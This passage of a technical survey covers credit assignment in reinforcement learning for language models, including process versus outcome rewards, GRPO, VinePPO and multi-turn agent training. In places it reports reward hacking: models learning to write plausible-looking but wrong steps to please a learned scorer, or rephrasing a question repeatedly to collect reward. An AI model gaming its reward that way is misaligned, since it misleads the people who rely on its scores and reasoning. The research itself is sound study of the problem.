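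Choosing the step rewards and the values together solves this problem. Among the explanations that fit the data, the learner favours the one that predicts the highest return. The true explanation predicts 0.40, so the learner tries option 1 and finds the prediction correct. If the false explanation had been right, the total would have been 0.38, and the learner would have dropped the explanation that predicted 0.40.

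Chen and colleagues prove that when the total reward is at most 1, this method needs no more than order CH³/ε² episodes, multiplied by a measure of how many reward and value functions the learner considers. C is the coverage of the best possible data set, measured for the policy it covers worst. This is again only about H times as many episodes as a similar algorithm needs with step rewards.

### When adding up hides the pattern

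This guarantee is useful only if C is reasonably small. Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which C is enormous and learning from totals is practically impossible, though learning from step rewards is still easy.

The problem contains a hidden direction, v, which we can picture as an arrow of length 1 in a space with d dimensions. The learner has a long list of possible directions and guesses one of them, a. The overlap between the two, written a·v, is 1 if the guess is right and at most 2/3 otherwise. The average rewards are:

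- (1 + a·v + b)/3 at the first step, where b is 1/3 for the right guess and 0 for any other;
- (1 − a·v)/3 at the second step, whatever the learner does there.

With step rewards, the second reward measures how close the learner's guess was and gives one linear equation for the d coordinates of v. If the rewards had no noise, d suitable guesses would be enough to solve for v, but with noise the learner needs about d²/ε² episodes.

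The term a·v appears in the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The average total is 7/9 for the right guess and 2/3 for every wrong one, however close, so the learner can only try the directions on the list one by one. The list can grow exponentially with the dimension d, and in 200 dimensions it can hold at least 4 × 10¹⁷ directions. By comparison, the formula for step rewards gives 4 million episodes for ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

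Every guess in this problem leads to its own state, so no dataset of reasonable size covers every state. A learner with step rewards doesn't need that coverage because the linear pattern lets it judge directions it has never tried, but adding the two rewards together removes that pattern.

### When every step has to be right

A final score can also be uninformative when the data cover every step well. Suppose the teacher in the exam reports only whether all twenty answers are correct. The pupil's problem is then like opening the lock without being able to see when it jams. The pupil can work out the answers in one attempt from ticks and crosses and in 20 from totals, but needs about half a million attempts on average with this report.

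Ren and Xie prove a general version for data collected in advance. They construct a family of problems in which the outcome is a success only if all H steps are right. For any learning method, at least one problem in the family leaves an average shortfall of at least

¼ × (1 − n/2^(H−1))

after n trajectories. To get the shortfall below 1/8, the learner needs more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is about 268 million for H = 30. Actions have fixed effects in these problems, and C is at most 2. The proof exploits the rarity of informative outcomes. Almost every trajectory fails, and it would have failed under almost any set of correct answers.

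When the final score is a total, each answer contributes the same amount whatever the other answers are. When every answer has to be right, a single mistake fails the whole test, and the outcome doesn't show which other answers were right. Ren and Xie measure this loss of information with a coefficient, κ, which is large if very different step rewards produce nearly the same outcomes on the available data. For a pupil who guesses at random, two answer keys that differ in one question give different outcomes on only 2 of the 2ᴴ possible answer sheets, so κ is at least 2^(H−1). A second coefficient measures how much information about step rewards the Bellman equation loses when returns are not simple sums. If both coefficients are moderate and the way the step rewards combine meets certain conditions, the number of trajectories that a version of their algorithm needs grows only polynomially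 with H.

The exponential figure applies to data in which success is extremely rare. A policy that is already right at 90% of steps, with independent errors, gets all 30 steps right in about 4% of episodes, so successes appear regularly in its data.

Rare success also weakens the learning signal for policy-gradient methods. If each of H steps is independently right with probability p, the chance of complete success is pᴴ. A small increase in p raises this chance by Hp^(H−1) times the increase, and raises the average number of correct steps by H times the increase. With p = 0.95 and 100 steps, the first effect is 0.6% of the second. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) suggests rewarding the number of correct steps at first, then gradually shifting the reward to complete success as the policy improves, although the first stage requires scores for individual steps.

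### How often to inspect

A designer can also compromise by checking only some of the steps. Emadi asks how far apart the checks can be, using factory production lines as a main example.

Suppose an item is either good or defective after each stage, and every later stage has a 5% chance of switching its condition. The item's condition 50 stages later is then very weak evidence of whether the first stage worked. Emadi describes this with two numbers. The first, Δ², measures how much the probabilities of the next state differ between a good step and a bad one. The second, η, is the largest share of this difference that can remain after one more step. If each stage switches the item's condition with probability p, η is (1 − 2p)², which is 0.81 for p = 0.05.

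The proof multiplies these shares together. After k more steps, at most ηᵏΔ² of the difference is left, and detecting a difference of that size takes about 1/(ηᵏΔ²) final results. Turning this around, n final results can't reliably distinguish good from bad at steps further from the end than about

ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η)

which Emadi calls the critical horizon. With a million results and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps if η = 0.9 and 32 steps if η = 0.7. Doubling the amount of data adds fewer than 7 steps when η = 0.9.

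Running the rest of the process many times from the same starting point adds limited information, because the results tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.2, even 500 runs provide no more information than 5 independent ones. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 for a language model solving school mathematics problems. At that level, no number of runs provides more information than about two independent ones.

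An inspection restarts the decay, so the difficulty of judging a step depends on how far away the next inspection is. If every step has the same η, the designer should space the inspections evenly to make the longest gap as short as possible. Emadi gives the example of a chip factory with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2. With η = 0.85, the critical horizon is 47 stages, so the factory needs one inspection in the middle. With η = 0.9, the horizon is 72 stages, so the final test may be enough. In a simulation with 20 steps and three inspections, even spacing reduced the worst-case error by 40% to 47% compared with the alternatives. Inspections should be closer together around steps that blur the signal more than others.

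Longer processes need almost proportionally more inspections. Suppose η = 0.9, Δ² = 1 and the designer can collect H² final results for a process of H steps. The gaps between inspections can then be at most 2 ln H/ln(1/0.9) steps. A 1,000-step process allows gaps of up to 131 steps and so needs 7 inspections, while a 10,000-step process allows gaps of up to 174 steps and needs 57. In general, the number of inspections must grow at least in proportion to H/log H to keep the growth in data polynomial.

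However, a step that is hard to judge from the final result also has little effect on that result. In the example with a critical horizon of 110 steps, choosing the bad version of a step at that distance instead of the good one lowers the chance of final success by at most about 0.0005. That one mistake is almost harmless if only the final result matters. Inspecting individual steps is more valuable when the steps matter in themselves, as in a proof where a later error happens to cancel an earlier one.

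It is also valuable when the blurring comes from the learner's later behaviour, which can improve. Like "invest" in the two-state example, the first choice in the lock matters much more once the learner makes the later choices well.

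## Scoring reasoning steps or final answers

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an answer to a hard maths problem can be tens of thousands of tokens long. If the final answer is a number, a program can check it with very little computation, but checking the reasoning takes a person or another model. Researchers have compared scoring final answers with scoring reasoning steps since 2022, and they disagree about whether scoring the steps is worth the extra effort.

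### One action or thousands

We can describe the task as a contextual bandit. The question is the context, the whole answer is a single action, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. With 50,000 possible tokens and an answer of 500 tokens, there are about 10²³⁴⁹ actions, so the model has to generalize from the few it tries. We can also describe the task as an MDP in which each token is an action, the state is the question plus all the tokens so far, and the reward is 0 until the last token.

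REINFORCE makes the same update whether each token or the whole answer is treated as an action, because without discounting, the return from every token is the final reward. Treating each token as an action helps only if the learner estimates the value of unfinished answers.

Those estimates are easier to get for text. In most MDPs, the learner has to find out where its actions lead, and it can't return to an earlier state. In text generation, the next state is the text so far plus the new token, and a trainer can feed any unfinished answer back into the model and have it continue. If 3 of 10 continuations reach the correct answer, the unfinished answer has a value of about 0.3. If the model then adds a step and 8 of 10 continuations succeed, the step has an estimated advantage of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models,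 warns that restarting from text may not exactly reproduce the computation that produced it, which adds some noise.

### Two early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. One version learned only from final answers. Given five worked examples, it wrote its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right number. Another version learned to imitate solutions written by people.

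The researchers also trained two kinds of scorer. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer. A *process reward model* predicts whether the steps so far are correct. To train the process model, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. At test time, the language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a scorer. People then checked the reasoning behind a sample of the correct answers.

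| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
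| Human solutions, then process model's scores | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as training on full human solutions, and it needed only a few tokens of human-written text per problem instead of hundreds. But more of the reasoning was wrong. In one solution, the model stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks. The figures for reasoning errors are rough because the people checking the solutions often disagreed. The 19.8% error rate would be 7.9% if both checkers had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

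The outcome model could also judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. For the model that had never seen step labels, flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when they trained it on the outcome model's scores instead of directly on final answers.

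The last row of the table comes from a myopic method, which treated every step as its own episode. At each step, the researchers sampled 96 next steps, kept the one with the highest process score and continued from there. They then trained the model on the resulting solutions. It did about as well as the model in the row above, which learned from scores for whole solutions.

A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels. The OpenAI researchers used models built on GPT-4 and problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. When choosing solutions to label, the researchers favoured wrong ones that the current scorer had rated highly. The process model scores a solution by multiplying the scores it gives the steps, so nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 give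 0.18.

The process model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems when choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The outcome model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the process model as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent maths and science exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

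The two scorers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller models. They trained all the small scorers on the same solutions and used the large process model instead of people to provide the labels. Scorers trained on step labels still did best at every amount of data. Labeling whole solutions with the large model also worked better than checking only the final answers, because the model could reject a right answer that came from bad reasoning.

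Lightman and colleagues list three differences from the earlier work by Uesato and colleagues: a more capable base model, harder problems and far more feedback. The base model probably matters least, since step labels also outperformed outcome labels with small models pretrained using about 200 times less compute. Lightman and colleagues used 800,000 step labels, compared with 9,856 in the earlier work. Uesato and colleagues also started their process model from the parameters of their outcome model, whose predictions already matched most step labels, so the two models had little room to differ.

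### Choosing answers and training on scores

Lightman and colleagues used their scorers only to choose among finished answers, not to train the model that wrote them. A scorer that is good enough for choosing answers may not be good enough for training.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is wrong but contains a pattern that earns the highest possible score. A scorer choosing among 100 answers will see such an answer in about 1% of problems, and one choosing among 1,860 will see one in about 17%. If the model trains on the scores, however, each of these answers makes the pattern more likely in the next round. The pattern can become common, and the scorer then has to judge answers unlike any in its training data. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that the model earns a high score without doing what the designer wanted.

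Most of the improvement in the earlier experiment also came from choosing among solutions. Using the process model to pick solutions reduced wrong answers from 22.3% to 14.1%, and also training on its scores reduced them only slightly more, to 12.9%.

### The same credit for every token

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs neither a step scorer nor an estimate of the value of unfinished answers:

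1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, rᵢ.
3. The advantage of answer i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward)/(the group's standard deviation).
4. Every token in the answer gets this advantage.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a correct answer gets a score of +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. A useless detour in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. As with REINFORCE, these errors in credit have to average out over many answers. One further rule limits how much a single update can change the model, and another keeps the model close to a reference copy.

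GRPO treats each whole answer as one action and uses the mean reward for a group of answers to the same question as the baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI used it to train a reasoning model. The company trained the first version, R1-Zero, without human solutions. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response had the required format. Over 10,400 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

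DeepSeek-AI also tried process reward models and gives three reasons for abandoning them. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is correct is also hard, since labels from models may be unreliable and labels from people cost too much at scale. Third, a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process. The company found process models useful for choosing among answers and guiding a search, but their benefit in training didn't justify the added computation and complexity. It adds that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

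The company avoided value networks for a related reason. A value network must predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, but a reasoning model often goes back and corrects itself, so an early mistake may not affect that reward. In a test on MATH, PPO with a value network did much worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95, and nearly as well when λ was 1. At 0.95, a reward that comes 100 tokens later directly contributes only 0.6% of its full weight, so PPO relies heavily on the value network.

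Final-answer rewards work only where a program can check the answer, and DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they are hard to check. To make the final R1 model more helpful in general conversation, the company used learned reward models that score whole responses. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in that training stage, because longer training on them could cause reward hacking.

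### Estimating a step's value from continuations

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) kept the final answer as the only reward but improved how PPO divides credit among the steps. At each step of an answer, it samples nine continuations from the current model and uses the share that succeed as the value. A step's advantage is the change in this value. Most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success, which helps explain why giving every token the same credit works at all.

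The researchers also checked PPO's value network against 256 continuations from each state. The network explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, which is good by the usual measure. But when they used it to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. A network can explain most of the variation by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help compare two steps in the same solution.

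Nine continuations give an unbiased but noisy estimate, with a standard error of 0.17 if the true value is 0.5. Sampling them made each update up to five times slower for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter model. On MATH, the smaller model still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO took, with a ninth of the updates. The larger model took about two-thirds of the time. Both models ended with higher accuracy than with PPO or GRPO.

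As in RUDDER, the credit for each step is the change in the expected final reward. A step therefore earns credit only if it makes the model more likely to reach the right answer, regardless of how good it looks to a scorer.

### Progress under a different policy

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) also scores a step by the change in the probability of success, but measures it under a second policy, called the *prover*. The model receives the final reward plus a bonus proportional to each step's advantage under the prover.

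Using the model's own advantages as the bonus would only make each update larger, because a policy-gradient learner already weights its actions by them. An extremely strong prover doesn't help either, since it succeeds after both good and bad steps, and a very weak prover fails after both. A simple way to build a stronger prover is to give the model K attempts and count a success if any of them works. If p is the model's success rate, the prover's is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If the model succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% of the time after another, a prover with K = 50 succeeds over 99% of the time after either, so its results barely distinguish the two steps.

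| Attempts (K) | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In the experiments with search, four attempts worked better than two or 32. In training, a prover with 2 billion parameters worked best, even when the model being trained had 9 billion parameters.

Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict the prover's advantages, which avoids sampling continuations at every step. Models trained with these predictions as a bonus scored over 7 percentage points higher on MATH than models trained on outcome scores alone, and they reached the same accuracy about six times faster. Earlier automatic step scores, they report, had improved results by only 1% to 2%. The bonus helps mainly with exploration. When an answer fails, outcome training discourages every step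 in it, while the bonus still rewards the steps that made success more likely.

When the model was rewarded with a strong prover's action values instead of its advantages, it learned to rephrase the question over and over without solving it. If the prover succeeds 90% of the time from the question, it also succeeds 90% of the time after a rephrasing, so ten rephrasings receive a total reward of 9 under action values and 0 under advantages. Jia and colleagues used their two-room example to predict this failure for a learner that adds up action values.

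### Step scores as a fallback

GRPO learns nothing from a question if all the answers in the group are wrong, because every advantage is then 0. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 85% of groups of 16 answers will be all wrong. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that, before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward on 45.6% of the questions in MATH and 82.9% of those in a harder collection. One pass of GRPO training reduced these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

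Their method uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses a process reward model only when every answer is wrong. In that case, each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, and the method compares these sums across the group. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six maths tests.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
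|---|---|
| Final answers (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final answers (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of the step scores | 10.0% |
| VeriGate's step scores on every question | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average rose from 42.0% with GRPO to 43.6%. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12% for the two models, but these are averages of relative gains, which small tests can inflate. On AIME 2024, for example, going from 2 to 3 correct answers out of 30 counts as a 50% gain. The larger effect was the small model's drop in accuracy when step scores replaced final answers entirely.

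VeriGate's fallback is also risky because it reinforces parts of answers even though all the answers are wrong. Adding up later scores could also favour long answers. If all scores are positive, ten steps at 0.8 give the first step a total of 8, while five better steps at 0.9 give it 4.5. Zhang describes a 2025 method, PURE, that avoids this by valuing each state by its lowest later score instead of the sum.

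Another way to avoid a learned scorer is to compare the model's steps with a reference solution. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) does this on GSM8K with a half-billion-parameter model. The process reward is the proportion of correct steps, and the paper tests it alone and in three mixtures with a final-answer reward. A fixed reference can't develop new blind spots during training, but a valid solution that takes a different route may get no credit.

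### Whether step scores teach sound reasoning

Uesato and colleagues provide the best evidence that step feedback improves reasoning, because they had people check the solutions. Training on human solutions gave fewer flawed steps than training on final answers, even when accuracy was similar. Training on the process model's scores kept flawed reasoning at 3.8%, with no sign that the trained model had learned to exploit the scorer's errors. But that training lasted at most five rounds and began with a model that already imitated human solutions.

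Longer training on a learned scorer can have the opposite effect. Agrawal and colleagues compared two models on hard problems, where both got under 2% of final answers right. The model trained on the product of the step scores got 0.51 from the scorer it had trained with, while the VeriGate model got 0.20. A second scorer, which neither model had trained with, gave them 0.03 and 0.14. The first model had learned to write orderly, numbered steps that raised its score from the first scorer but contained basic errors. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a model "may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". VeriGate's higher score from the second scorer suggests better reasoning, but that scorer is also a learned model and may miss some errors too.

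Progress scores reward any step that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not the step is sound. Setlur and colleagues, who use these scores, argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. Like Kazemnejad and colleagues, they judged their models by final answers. Both sets of results therefore show that better credit assignment helps models solve more problems, but not whether the reasoning is sound.

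A designer who wants sound reasoning needs a scorer that can recognise it, and has to keep checking the scores against people's judgements as the model's answers change. In maths, rewarding the final answer also encourages sound reasoning to some extent, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect this effect to be weaker in other domains. For example, if the reward is a user's reported satisfaction, a manipulative step may raise it.

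## Conversations and tool-using agents

Nothing outside a language model changes while it works on a maths problem, but in a conversation each reply affects what the user writes next, and a model that uses tools (an *agent*) can change files, databases and bookings as it works. Researchers usually treat one complete reply or tool call as a single action, called a *turn*. Zhang reports that agent tasks often take 10 to 100 turns and more than 100,000 tokens. If the only feedback is one score for the whole task and the task fails, a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct calls after it.

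### Why a model guesses instead of asking

A trainer can avoid this by scoring each reply separately, but such scores discourage the model from asking questions. Suppose a user's request for a program has two equally likely meanings. The right program is worth 1 to the user, and the effort of reading subtracts 0.3 for any program and 0.05 for a short question. If the trainer scores only the current reply, a guess earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on average and a question earns −0.05, so the model learns to guess.

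Over the whole conversation, asking first gives a higher average total reward than guessing. If the model asks and then writes the right program, the total is 1 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.65. If it guesses, the total is 0.7 half the time and 0.4 the other half, when the user has to correct it and read a second program, so the average is 0.55. Like "invest" in the two-state example, asking brings a small penalty now and leads to a better state.

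The model shouldn't always ask, though. If its first guess is right with probability p, guessing gets an average total reward of 0.4 + 0.3p. When p is above 5/6, that is more than the 0.65 it averages by asking.

### Scoring a reply by what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, train a model on scores for the conversation that follows each reply:

1. The model writes a reply.
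2. A second language model plays the user, who has a goal that the first model can't see. The two continue the conversation for up to w more turns.
3. The trainer scores the conversation. The score combines the quality of the final result, another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and a penalty for length.
4. The average score over several simulated conversations becomes the reward for the reply.

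This reward is an estimate of the reply's action value, cut off after w turns. With w = 0, it is an ordinary immediate reward.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote a complete function that also put everything in lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. The complete function scored higher for the helpfulness of the single reply. Both replies scored 0 for the task result, because the function was wrong and the question contained no program. The question did much better when the score included two or three simulated turns.

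Wu and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on three tasks with a simulated user. They also tested the original model with an instruction to ask clarifying questions.

| Task | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
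| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

CollabLLM also wrote 18% to 30% fewer tokens per conversation than the original model. On the document task, looking one, two or three turns ahead gave better results than any of the immediate rewards the researchers tried. They recommend two turns as a compromise between quality and the amount of computation.

The gains in the table are modest. A language model also played the user in both training and testing, so CollabLLM may partly have learned to suit simulated users. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a study in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. They took longest with the model that had only been told to ask questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over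 and over". A participant who used CollabLLM also reported having to repeat information.

The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a test it hadn't trained for, which mixes ambiguous and clear questions. It asked about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it also asked unnecessarily about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### Practising on someone else's conversations

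Simulating conversations takes a lot of computation. A method that uses less treats everything before the last reply in a recorded conversation as fixed context and trains the model only on that reply, which turns the task into a contextual bandit.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains that this method has the same weakness as behaviour cloning. If the model misunderstands the user on turn 1, it has had no practice at continuing from that misunderstanding, because the recorded replies came from another model. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors after their own earlier errors, which makes this weakness more serious. The method also never teaches the model how an early reply affects later ones.

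Their alternative, REFUEL, lets the model create its own conversations:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user, and the trainer picks one of its turns at random.
2. The model writes two different replies at that turn, and each version of the conversation continues to the end.
3. A reward model scores the two complete conversations, r and r′. Their difference, r − r′, is on average the difference between the action values of the two replies.
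4. The trainer fits the new policy so that the ratio between the probabilities of the two replies changes by a factor of e^(η(r − r′)), where η sets the size of the update.

For example, if η = 1 and one conversation scores 0.5 higher, the probability of the reply that led to it, relative to that of the other reply, should increase by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The two conversations share a history, so the value of that history cancels when the trainer subtracts one score from the other, and the method needs no separate value network.

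Gao and colleagues tested the two weaknesses separately. They varied whether the model practised on recorded conversations or its own, and whether it trained on the last reply or on replies throughout the conversation. GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the original in 500 test conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model on the fifth turn.

| | Recorded earlier turns | Model's own earlier turns |
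|---|---|---|
| Training on the last reply | 48.4% | 57.8% |
| Training on replies at any turn | 54.6% | 59.4% (REFUEL) |

Training the model on its own conversations helped most. With 500 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between 57.8% and 59.4% could be due to chance. But REFUEL also did better than last-reply training on turns 2, 3 and 4.

On the first turn, however, the model trained on the last reply of recorded conversations did better than REFUEL, winning 60.0% of comparisons to REFUEL's 54.6%. A reply that prepares for later turns may look worse at first, although Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation. On the fourth and fifth turns, their 8-billion-parameter model also did better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

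### What a whole-task reward improves

Agents can also learn from a single reward for completing a task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained models this way with GRPO, which gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. They used four tasks:

- In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, with up to 70 moves.
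- In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees which tests fail, and can revise the program, for up to 10 turns.
- In BFCL, it carries out a user's requests by calling software tools, for up to 24 turns.
- In InterCode-SQL, it queries a database, for up to 10 turns.

The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded at least once in eight attempts. The "varied limits" columns show results from a modified form of training, explained below.

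| Task | Original, quarter of turns | GRPO, quarter of turns | Varied limits, quarter of turns | Original, all turns | GRPO, all turns | Varied limits, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

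With all the turns available, GRPO training raised success on every task. With a quarter of the turns, it made no difference or slightly lowered success. This isn't because fewer turns make the tasks impossible, since an agent can in principle solve any of the programming and database tasks in one turn.

To find out what had improved, Zhu and colleagues put the original and trained models in the same states, half drawn from each model's attempts. They sampled 16 next actions from each model in every state and compared their average quality. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of states in DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% in FrozenLake. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for the whole task rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.10.

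The result changed when the researchers introduced an error just before the comparison. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model edited the program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained model now chose better in 65.7% of states in FrozenLake and 67.3% in DeepCoder-MT. It also completed the task more often, in 51.3% of cases against 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in DeepCoder-MT. In BFCL, it corrected 41.4% of failed tool calls on its next turn, compared with 27.2% for the original model.

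The trained model had therefore learned to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns. Suppose one model succeeds on its first try 40% of the time and has a 10% chance of fixing a failure on each later turn. Another succeeds first time only 30% of the time but has a 25% chance of fixing a failure. Their success rates depend on how many turns they have:

| Turns allowed | Better first try | Better at fixing failures |
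|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 46% | 48% |
| 10 | 77% | 95% |

Training with a generous turn limit doesn't encourage the model to succeed early, because an attempt that succeeds on turn 10 gets the same reward as one that succeeds on turn 1. This also affects how to read the comparison of single actions. In FrozenLake, the researchers scored each move by its exact action value, assuming perfect play afterwards and a discount factor of 0.95. A two-move detour lowers that score by about 10% but doesn't change the training reward if the agent still reaches the goal in time, so some of the trained model's "worse" moves may only be slower. In DeepCoder-MT, the score was the share of tests that the next program passed, which is an immediate reward. A program that fails but shows where the bug is would score badly even if it made later success more likely.

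Small changes in single actions can still make a large difference over a long task. In a set of command-line tasks, the original model assigned only slightly lower probability to the trained model's individual actions than to its own. But the trained model's successful attempts, taken as a whole, were far more probable under its new policy than under the old one. If a model must choose the right action 20 times in a row, raising the chance of each right choice from 50% to 90% raises its chance of success from about one in a million to 12%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the model choose sound actions more consistently, without necessarily teaching it new ones.

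Their remedy for the dependence on extra turns is to vary the turn limit during training. For each task, the trainer picks a limit between 10% and 100% of the usual number of turns and tells the model how many remain. An attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward. With a tight limit, the model can't rely on fixing mistakes later, so it learns to choose its actions more carefully from the start. When models were limited to a quarter of the usual turns, this training raised success by an average of 7.5 points across the four tasks, two model sizes and three training algorithms. It didn't reduce average success when they had all the usual turns. It also improved the quality of single actions, which matters for agents that make payments or delete records, since extra turns may not be enough to undo a mistake.

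### Learning the value of a turn

Another approach credits each turn with the change in the estimated chance of success, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did for reasoning steps. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a value network to make these estimates at the start of each turn and before each token. The turn's advantage sets the average credit for a reply, and the token advantages divide that credit among its tokens.

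To keep the two levels separate, the method subtracts a constant from the token advantages so that they average zero in each reply. If a turn has an advantage of 0.4 and two tokens have adjusted advantages of +0.1 and −0.1, their final advantages are 0.5 and 0.3. In a test on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, removing the subtraction lowered the success rate from 72.8% to 55.0%.

DeepSeek-AI had avoided value networks for long reasoning, but this one worked well on agent tasks. The table gives success rates on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The table also includes GiGPO, which compares similar states instead of learning values.

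| Model size | Task | GRPO | GiGPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.9% |
| 1.5 billion | WebShop | 56.8% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| 7 billion | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.2% | 95.5% |
| 7 billion | WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% | 76.0% |

VETTA's value network also needed little compute. A version with two layers did better than one with all 28 and cut the time spent on value estimates by about 90%. Chen and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from the GiGPO paper. For VETTA, they repeated the tests but not the training. The results in the last row are too close to show that VETTA is better than GiGPO.

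### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

GiGPO (Feng et al., 2025) assigns credit to individual turns without a value network. It finds states that recur across a group of attempts and compares the actions taken from them. Each turn's advantage is the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt plus an advantage from this comparison.

Suppose an agent reaches the same page of search results in two attempts at a shopping task. In one attempt it buys the right item two turns later, so with a discount factor of 0.95 its return from that page is 0.95² = 0.90. In the other it buys the item ten turns later, for a return of 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. GRPO gives the two attempts equal credit because both succeeded, while GiGPO gives more credit to the click that led to the faster purchase.

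GiGPO depends on states recurring. If a state occurs only once, there is nothing to compare it with, and the turn gets only the credit for the whole attempt. Zhu and colleagues found that GiGPO improved single actions in FrozenLake, where attempts often pass through the same square, but didn't reliably do so in DeepCoder-MT, where two attempts rarely produce the same program. With a quarter of the turns, GiGPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success in FrozenLake from 30.3% to 38.4%, but in DeepCoder-MT success fell from 34.0% to 28.8%.

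### Going back to try something else

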